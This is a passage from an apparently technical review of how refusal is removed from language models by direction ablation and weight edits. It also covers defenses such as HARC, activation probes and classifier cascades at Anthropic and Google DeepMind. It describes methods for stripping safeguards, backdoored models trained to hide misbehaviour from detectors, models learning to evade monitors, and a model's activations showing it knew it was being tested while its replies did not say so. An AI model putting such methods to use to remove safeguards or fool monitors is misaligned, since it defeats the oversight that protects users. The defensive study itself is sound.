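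At step 50, removing the top three directions cut refusals of safe prompts from 100% to 0%. But every answer in the check of harmless requests was then empty or nonsensical, so counting refusals alone would have wrongly suggested that the removal had fixed the model. The study covers one model with one random seed, and a second run might well give different results.

### Varied refusals and the number of dimensions

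Knowing why refusal is concentrated in so few directions would make hardening easier to plan. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes this to how refusals begin. Models usually learn to refuse from examples that open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry".

Every token in a model's vocabulary has an output vector w, and the model favors a token when its last-layer activation points along that vector. Suppose a training refusal begins with token r. The gradient of the loss on that token is

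g = (average output vector under the model's current predictions) − wᵣ

Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so toward wᵣ. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activation for every harmful request toward the same vector. It also pushes earlier layers in related ways, and a shared direction builds up.

To measure the concentration, Labunets uses stable rank, which is the total squared strength divided by the squared strength of the top direction. It equals 1 when everything lies along one direction. For the list of opening tokens alone, he proves that

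stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common opening)

Sixteen equally common openings give a value of 16. But if half of all refusals begin with "I", the value is 2, however varied the others are. Adding a few unusual refusals to a large standard set would therefore change the value very little.

The activations never reach such high values. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the differences between harmful requests and the harmless average had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. To test whether more varied refusals raise the stable rank, Labunets taught copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, giving each copy 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 ways to begin a refusal. When each copy first refused at least 60% of the questions, those with more openings had higher stable ranks and lost fewer refusals to ablation. At the worst point in training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage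 points with 8 openings and by 37.5 with 16.

This gives some support to Abu Shairah and colleagues, who suspected that short, repetitive refusals make the signal easy to find. The evidence is thin, though, because if those rates come from the same 40 questions, the gap between 55 and 37.5 points is seven questions. The attack also removed just one direction, and a signal with a stable rank of 2 or 3 may not survive an attacker who removes several.

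The Llama-2-7B results allow a rough check on another model. Stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the top direction, which gives about 1.9 after latent adversarial training, 2.0 for the released model and 2.3 after training on perturbed embeddings. Refusal rates after removing each version's own direction follow the same order, at 16.9%, 20.4% and 38.1%. But when the latent-trained model's direction is removed from all three, the latent-trained model refuses most, despite having the lowest stable rank. Three models are too few to settle much, but the results suggest that a higher stable rank makes the attacker's estimate less accurate without making refusal much harder to remove. If so, varied refusals would, like the decoy, be weak against attackers with better estimates.

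### One direction, a cone or a separate sense of harm

These measurements all rely on assumptions about how a model represents refusal, and researchers disagree about this. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough to switch refusal off. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions using gradients instead of subtracting averages. A direction had to suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged.

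They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. Cones with up to five dimensions turned up in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In the larger cones some directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

Removing one of the directions weakened the other in later layers, even though the two were at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that could be removed without changing each other's presence in the activations, and found several that still controlled refusal. The weakening is a problem for the decoy defense, which relies on a right angle to keep its signal separate from refusal.

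Robustness depends on how many directions an attacker has to remove, which a count of the directions that affect refusal doesn't measure. Removing a single direction often suppresses refusal, which would not happen if any one of the mechanisms that seem to be behind refusal could sustain it alone. This suggests that refusal needs most of these mechanisms at once, which gives the attacker a choice of targets. There is some redundancy too, since on Gemma-2-2B, removing more of the independent directions together steadily raised attack success, which overtook the standard method at four directions.

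Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse at the last formatting token, but by whether they were harmful at the last request token. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer still fell in the harmful group there.

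*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested whether the two signals do different jobs by adding a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A reader of the authors' forum summary, which has the same title, objected that answering "No" isn't refusing. The authors replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting words that models use to refuse. That possibility weakens the refusal half of the test, because a direction that simply favors negative words would produce "No" whether or not the model's judgment had changed. The opposite answers still show that the two directions differ.

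Later evidence mostly supports a partial separation between harmfulness directions and refusal directions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found only weak similarity between the two in attacks spread over several conversation turns. Harmfulness remained easier to read from the activations than refusal did.

### What each view predicts for hardening

One new estimate of the refusal direction was enough to make the attack work again on the DeepRefusal version with a removal probability of 0.3. The four hardened Llama-3-8B models that Muhamed and colleagues attacked mostly withstood a single new estimate but not repeated ones. The single-direction view describes those four models poorly, because if refusal always depended on one direction, hardening could only move that direction, and one new estimate should make the attack work again.

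A cone of refusal directions would produce the slow climb they observed, because each round would remove one more direction that refusal can use. Attacks with directions from the cones almost never worked on the finished DeepRefusal model, although a cone might also predict that training against one direction leaves its neighbors exposed. Training on one direction can apparently protect others nearby, at least on Llama-3-8B.

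If a model recognizes harm in a separate step before it refuses, that would explain why rewording attacks still worked against every defense in the Llama-3-8B comparison. The three views suggest different places for a defender to work, but they can all be true, since a model could recognize harm at one token and then refuse through a cone at another.

### Tying harm recognition to refusal

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a defense on the separation view and measured the model's internals before and after applying it. They plotted each prompt by its harmfulness and refusal signals in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Plain harmful requests scored high on both. Prompts that give the model a persona without rules kept the harmfulness signal but lost the refusal signal, while CodeAttack's programming tasks suppressed both. PAIR's rewordings lost the harmfulness signal but kept the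 refusal signal.

The PAIR result conflicts with that of Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR lowers the refusal signal and fails when they restore that signal. The teams used different models and estimated their refusal directions differently, so either result could be specific to its setup. One of the main observations behind hardening the refusal direction may therefore not hold in every setup.

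HARC trains the model so that harmful requests activate both directions. The loss on a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

where h and r are the cosines of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.3, a prompt with h = 0.4 and r = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.2, so training raises only its refusal signal. Harmless prompts have a loss whenever either cosine is above zero. The same losses apply while the model writes its answer, because its activations often show that an answer is harmful even when it missed the harm in the request.

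After training, the model's internal representations of the persona prompts and PAIR's rewordings moved into the region of plain harmful requests, while those of CodeAttack prompts stayed among the harmless ones. Attack success followed the same pattern where the team measured both. On Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%, so general caution doesn't explain the gain. This is the clearest case so far of internal measurements showing which attack survives, and it counts as displacement because CodeAttack still works.

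Chua and colleagues argue that CodeAttack survives because a prompt at right angles to both directions provides almost no training signal. The mathematics doesn't support this, because a cosine is steepest at a right angle. More likely, training on plain harmful requests didn't carry over to requests written as code, which the model represents differently. Including such requests when estimating the directions, as the team suggests, might therefore help. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, CodeAttack's success rate fell much further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the gap may also depend on model size.

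HARC might make ablation easier. Its training pulled the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the late layers, so an attacker who removes one could also remove part of the other. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to defend against attackers who only write prompts, and they didn't test ablation or attacks tailored to the defense. When they retrained the hardened model on harmful examples, about 160 were enough to undo the hardening.

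## Experiments with probes that monitor internal activity

HARC and the other trained defenses change how a model represents harmful requests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead leave the model unchanged and use a probe to check its activations for signs of harm. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. But it protects only hosted models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe.

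### How a probe turns activations into an alarm

The simplest probe is a logistic classifier. For an activation x, it computes

p = σ(z), where z = w · x + b and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w form a direction in activation space, b shifts the result up or down, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b on labeled examples so that −ln p is small for harmful examples and −ln(1 − p) is small for harmless ones. With w = (1, 0.5) and b = −4, a harmful request at (4, 2) has z = 1 and a score of 0.73, and a harmless one at (1, 2) has z = −2 and a score of 0.12. The operator chooses the score at which the probe flags a request. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the harmful request, and with 0.8 it flags neither.

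A monitor should raise the alarm while the model is still writing, but training labels often cover a whole conversation. If a conversation starts innocently and turns harmful, its harmless opening is labeled harmful too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, averages the probe's score z over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm, and then weights the loss at each position in proportion to the exponential of that average. If three positions have averages of −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. Training therefore hardly penalizes the probe for a low score on the opening of a harmful conversation, while in a harmless conversation almost all of the penalty falls on the passage the probe scores highest.

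### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful requests while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real:

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If every alarm blocked a reply, the company would refuse 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real.

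Repeated checks make the false-alarm problem worse. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. At 1% per check, the chance would be 9.6%. A probe checks an AI agent many times during a long task, and any of those checks could interrupt the agent by mistake.

Research papers often summarize a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no company could use. Gao tested whether a probe could predict if an agent that had just read a malicious instruction in a tool result would carry it out. The AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38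 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance and considers 38 too few for a firm result. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible information caught 64% and 72% at the same setting, so the complete failure isn't typical.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α, a developer needs at least

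ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless examples. That is 59 for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 6,000 for 0.05%. Even then, the guarantee holds only if real traffic resembles the examples. On the agent test, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0%.

### Retraining the probe and training the model

When a new attack gets past a probe, the developer can add examples of it to the training data and fit the probe again:

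min over w, b of (probe's error on labeled examples), with the model's parameters θ fixed

Every request still produces the same activations as before. Only the boundary between "flag" and "pass" moves.

A different defense uses the probe's score to train the model itself:

min over θ of (loss on the model's ordinary task) + λ × (probe's score)

Here λ sets how much the score counts. Training can lower this sum by removing the harmful behavior, as the developer wants, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer responds while the behavior continues. Because either change lowers the sum, only the second defense puts pressure on the representation, and models trained under such pressure can learn to evade the monitor.

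When a monitor is part of the training objective, a low score from it is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. A developer who wants independent evidence has to keep at least one monitor out of the objective. HARC's objective also uses internal directions, but it is designed to make harmful prompts easier to detect, not harder.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) use the first defense. They kept Reflection AI's Beam model frozen and trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on its activations. They are interested in later using the probe's scores to train models, but they say it is an open question whether the probe would remain robust under that kind of optimization.

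Retraining only the probe avoids relocation, because the model's internal features stay where they are. Displacement is still possible, because attackers can look for harmful requests whose activations resemble those of harmless ones. If the harmful and harmless activations overlap completely at the layer a probe uses, retraining the probe at that layer cannot separate them, and the developer needs to use other layers or another kind of check. But the developer of a hosted model can at least respond after each attack.

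### Combining several detectors

If attackers can get past one detector, defenders can add others that look for different patterns. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, tested this on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then to hide the misbehavior from detectors.

Their ensemble has four detectors. One is linear and measures distance along the main directions of normal activity. Two are autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, and they flag anything they reconstruct badly. The fourth measures how far a sample lies from the normal average, allowing for how the features usually vary together. All four learn from normal samples only, and the ensemble flags a sample if any one of them does.

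Under one attack, the linear detector's detection rate fell to between 17% and 30%, while the autoencoders stayed at 100% on four of the five models. The combined detectors stayed at or above 86% when they used the models' activations. They did worse on attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. The ensemble's rate on these patterns fell to 78% for Llama-2. The paper's main results also give 69.1% for Llama-3, but another table gives 100% for what appears to be the same test.

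Neither of the two attackers trained against the whole ensemble. One didn't know which detectors were in use, and the other targeted only an autoencoder. The experiment shows that a model trained to evade one detector can often still be caught by another. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the ensemble would work against an attacker who knew all four detectors. For such an attacker, four detectors joined by a rule amount to one detector with more conditions to satisfy. Chaudhary and Barez argue that a model could meet all of those conditions only by giving up the harmful ability itself. This may be true, but testing it would require an attack on the full ensemble.

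The ensemble may also raise many false alarms, since any one detector can trigger it. For two of the models, the paper reports detection rates of 78% to 100% alongside AUROC values of only 0.66 to 0.78. A classifier that sorted every sample correctly would have an AUROC of 1, so the detection rates seem to count only the harmful samples caught. (The main results list an AUROC of 100% throughout, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

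On a second set of backdoored models, whose harmful activity looked much more like normal activity, the ensemble detected 79% to 86%, but only after the researchers lowered the alarm threshold from two standard deviations above the normal average to half a standard deviation. If scores on normal samples followed a bell curve, a single detector at that threshold would flag about 31% of them, and four independent detectors would together flag about 77%. The real detectors overlap, so the combined figure is probably lower, but no company could block that much harmless traffic.

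### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes check users' prompts for attempts to get help with cyberattacks, which are hard for a monitor to identify because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers.

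The main problem was prompt length. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each with z = 5, sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens whose other tokens have z = −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt would find the request, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high value. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The researchers compromised by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average.

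The threshold was chosen to minimize a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, which in turn counted two and a half times as much as a false alarm on a security question that merely resembles an attack. The table compares the resulting probe with a plain averaging probe and with two language models that classified the same prompts, and lower values are better throughout.

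| Test | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
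| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

The windowed probe does about as well as the language models on most tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it does much worse on the rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded each request once, with no feedback from the probe, and 42.5% of the reworded requests got past it. The paper calls this set "adaptive", but an attacker who tuned prompts against the probe should do at least as well. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

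A false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary prompts is also too high for a probe that blocks requests by itself. The researchers therefore studied a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. Such a cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

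### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to replace Anthropic's earlier constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange using activations from all the model's layers. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

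final z = 0.55 × (probe's z) + 0.45 × (classifier's z)

The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it affect any replies. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused in normal use. Even if every flagged query was harmless, the system's false alarms were at most 0.05% of traffic. The probe can be set to flag queries readily because a false alarm at this stage usually only requires some extra computing.

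Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four generations of the system and lists the compute each used relative to the oldest.

| System | Computing cost | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
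|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But the numbers are too small to show that the probe improved security. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about half the time. The results show more clearly that adding the probe cut costs by a factor of eight without an obvious loss of protection.

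These testers adapted to the system they were attacking, so their results are stronger evidence than a replay of old attacks. However, experts outside the paid program, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find attacks that worked on all the questions against the two-stage system without a probe. Anthropic has since automated more of this testing. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set out to match or exceed what all its paid testers could find collectively against its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, and marked the goal complete in October 2026. If automated attackers are that good, results from paid testers probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

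The testers also attacked the system as a whole, so their results don't show how well the probe would work alone. To measure that, Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched the Haiku classifier, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. None of these attacks was adapted to the probe, so the 1.4% figure applies only to fixed attacks.

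The same test gives a better reason to combine the probe with the Haiku classifier. Their scores agreed less than those of two language-model classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. Unlike the four-detector ensemble, the full Anthropic system has faced people trying to beat all of its parts at once.

### Probes for long agent sessions

Alfano and colleagues designed their probe for agents that use tools over many steps. It keeps a running memory of the session, and its training labels mark individual harmful passages. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, it flagged 5.44% of them and caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model that classified the text of the same passages, caught 72.7%.

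Part of this advantage may come from the labels. The same automated procedure labeled the training and test data, so the probe could learn that procedure's criteria, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so they can't give a probe information that an ideal reader of all that text would lack. The probe's practical advantages are lower cost and specialized training. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when the allowed false-alarm rate was low.

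The test sessions were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56%, or about 1 in 180, at the same threshold. Even so, automatically shutting down every flagged session would annoy a lot of programmers.

To test the probe against jailbreaks, Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks from an automated system that had adapted to Beam. The estimated share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped the probe fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77 without the probe. This second measure matters more to an attacker who can try many prompts. The attacking system never received feedback from the probe, so its attacks were adapted only to the model.

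### Translating activity into text

A probe can find only the kind of harm its designers chose to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes an activation in ordinary words. One language model turns the activation into text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original.

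Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its replies didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods because the tool's training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so even a well-written description can be wrong.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic wants more monitoring of internal activity because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that see only text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring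 in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

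## Evidence from released open-weight models

Successive public releases of open-weight models, which probes can't protect, are a rough test of hardening in practice. If developers were getting better at protecting refusal, it should be harder to remove from a new model than from its predecessor.

The developer of an optimization-based removal method says this is half true. The developer says direction-based removal usually works on older models but is "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones, while optimization-based removal still works. Young tested the claim in November 2026.

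### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young took an older and a newer model from each of four families, all with 22 to 32 billion parameters, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. Young edited every model with at least three direction-based methods and one optimization-based method, which adjusts the weights without estimating a refusal direction.

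For each method, an automated search tried 100 versions of the edit and kept the one that left the fewest refusals on practice prompts while barely changing how the model began its replies to harmless prompts. The edited models then responded to 972 held-out harmful prompts, and WildGuard, an automatic judge, identified the refusals.

The middle columns of the table show how many percentage points more often the newer model refused than the older one. The last column shows the share of prompts each model still refused after the edit that worked best on it.

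| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimization-based removal | Refusal after the best edit, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% → 4.0% |
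| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% → 18.0% |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's account well. The large Qwen pair is evidence against it, since the newer model resisted optimization-based removal more than direction-based removal. The newer Mistral model refused far more often than its predecessor before editing, but the edits eliminated that advantage.

An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the last column is the most relevant to security. The newer model kept more refusal in four of the five pairs, though by only 0.3 points in the Mistral pair, and no edited model refused more than 26.6% of the prompts. Even these figures overstate the protection, because Young also tested eight edited models published by other people, and four of them refused less than Young's own best edit of the same model. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%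 of the prompts, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%. Their average scores on tests of general ability stayed within about a point of the originals.

### The OLMo pair in detail

These are the refusal rates for the pair with the largest increase after direction-based removal:

| Edit | OLMo-2-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.1% | +0.8 |
| Direction-based, first method | 33.5% | 68.3% | +34.8 |
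| Direction-based, second method | 3.6% | 65.0% | +61.4 |
| Direction-based, third method | 27.3% | 41.7% | +14.4 |
| Optimization-based | 13.3% | 10.8% | −2.5 |

The average direction-based change is (34.8 + 61.4 + 14.4) / 3 ≈ 36.9 points. Whether that is more than chance depends on how much the results vary between runs of the search. Young repeated the search only for the small Qwen pair. The second run changed refusal rates by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. In that run, the pair's 14.2-point increase after optimization-based removal fell to zero.

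From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.15 points for a single run. The OLMo change is the difference between two averages of three runs each, so its standard deviation is

√(2 × 9.15² / 3) ≈ 7.5 points

The increase of 36.9 points is almost five times as large. But this calculation assumes that results vary equally at every refusal rate, and a rate near zero has little room to move. Young's second model therefore makes the standard deviation depend on the refusal rate p:

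0.83 × p × (1 − p)

That is about 3 points at a rate of 3.6% and about 19 points at 65%. Combining all six OLMo runs in this way gives a standard deviation of about 14 points for the average change. 36.9 points is still 2.7 times as large.

No other pair's increase clearly exceeds run-to-run variation under both statistical models. The large Qwen pair's increase of 34.4 points after optimization-based removal looks similar in size to OLMo's, but it rests on one run per language model. The increase is 2.7 standard deviations under the first statistical model and 1.7 under the second. The OLMo result is also somewhat fragile, because the estimate of run-to-run variation comes from much smaller language models. If the true variation is at the upper end of Young's estimate, the OLMo increase does not clearly exceed it under the second statistical model.

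For an attacker, the OLMo pair looks like displacement, because direction-based removal became much less effective while a different kind of edit worked about as well as before. It isn't known whether the developer intended this. Young mentions more varied refusal openings as a possible cause, since Labunets found that they weakened ablation in a small OLMo model. Young didn't measure how many dimensions refusal occupies, and researchers disagree about the number.

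### Why the verdict keeps changing

Some apparent resistance comes from a model's architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each layer's components before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of a direction that the edit removed. When Young corrected one direction-based method for this, refusal fell by a further 19.9 points on the newer Gemma model but only 4.2 on the older one. But the correction also lowered the newer model's average score on general-ability tests by 21.4 points. In the OLMo pair, it reduced the gap for that method only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so the rescaling explains little of the OLMo result.

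The choice of method can matter even more. One direction-based edit did not reduce refusals on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before the edit and 90.1% after it. The optimization-based edit left it refusing only 0.6%. Someone who tested only the direction-based edit would conclude that the model was very hard to attack.

The source of the prompts can reverse a result too. Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 from a collection of requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than the older one, but 6.8 points fewer of the public prompts. Together these give the small increase in the first table:

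(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ +4.7

With half as many code requests, the newer Gemma model would have looked about as easy to attack as the older one.

Results also depend on the attacker's budget, which here includes how much the edit may change the model's behavior on harmless prompts. Young tested other limits on this change using the practice prompts, and in three of the four main pairs, a different limit reversed which kind of removal had lost more effectiveness on the newer model. The published edits that nearly eliminated refusal in Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B also changed the models' replies to harmless prompts more than Young's edits did. Young's refusal rates therefore show what remains after a limited search, and a more persistent attacker could lower them.

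The judge is a less serious concern for the OLMo result, because a second judge, from the developer of Qwen, measured an increase of 32.3 points, close to WildGuard's 36.9. The second judge is a useful check because WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer, and the models' training data included about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard.

### What developers disclose

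Even a clear increase across all five pairs wouldn't show that hardening caused it. Newer models differ from older ones in size, architecture and training data, and their developers may have trained them on the public test prompts. In the large Qwen pair, the newer model has 27 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, uses a different mix of attention layers, and can also read images. By contrast, Muhamed and colleagues applied different defenses to the same model, so they could attribute differences in attack success to the defenses much more confidently. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which safety training and architecture both strongly predicted how easily refusal could be removed, and comparing two releases can't separate the effects of the two.

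Developers rarely say whether they trained their models to resist refusal removal. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. None of the reports mentioned training to resist tampering, which includes both retraining and edits to the weights. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tampering tests, and those examined harmful retraining. The researchers note that developers may use techniques without reporting them. Their survey covers none of the ten models that Young edited, so it can't explain the differences between those models.

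Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight language model Inkling, describes its approach in the more recent *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The summary lists safety testing, staged releases and research on separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, but doesn't mention making refusal harder to remove. If that separation succeeded, an attacker who removed refusal would gain much less, because the model wouldn't have the dangerous capabilities.

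*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in how their developers had built safety into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. After abliteration, an edit meant to remove refusals, the version with the full set of safety measures still refused most of 50 harmful prompts. The ordinary version lost many of its refusals, as did two larger open models, GLM-4 and Llama-3.3. This suggests that training can make refusal harder to remove, and it is better evidence than a comparison of model generations because the differences in training are known. But the model is very small, and 50 prompts are too few to support fine distinctions between versions.

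### What counts of modified models can show

Muhamed and colleagues take their count of more than 8,600 modified models from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for words that people use to advertise removed safeguards. By September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (model pages with their files) from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

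The number of separate successes against refusal is smaller than 8,608 because many repositories hold compressed copies of someone else's edited model. The search terms also included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models whose safeguards nobody had deliberately removed. For January 2024 to March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged ones, or about 2.4 copies per original. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies.

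Most of the modified models seem to work as advertised. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe prompts, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Sokhansanj didn't compare each modified model with its own original, so the gap is only a rough measure of the modifications' effect.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use these models. One person may download the same model repeatedly, for example each time they rent a new server. Sokhansanj could find no download figures for 837 of the repositories, and Hugging Face doesn't count copies shared through other sites. A single unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the modified ones together. The radio station WYSU (2026) reports that developers can't monitor the use of open-weight models because people run them on their own computers.

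The counts are even weaker evidence of whether defenses work, because they leave out failed attempts. Someone who tries to remove a model's refusals and fails is unlikely to upload the result. A hardened model could therefore have few modified versions because many attempts to modify it failed, or because few people wanted to modify it.

OLMo-2-32B is an example of the second possibility. It was the only one of Young's ten models for which Young found no modified version published by anyone else, yet one direction-based edit cut its refusal rate from 83.2% to 3.6%. The share of modified models based on Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that Phi's safeguards are hard to remove, but the OLMo result is a reason to doubt that inference. Phi may have become less popular with the people who make modified models.

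Growth in the counts is just as ambiguous. 10a Labs counted about 89 original modified models per month before an automated editing tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 per month afterward. The tool made the work much easier for people with little technical knowledge, so output could have risen even if new models had become somewhat harder to edit. The mix of models also changed, with Chinese models rising from 1% of new modified releases in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the counts are not evidence that their refusals were easier to remove.
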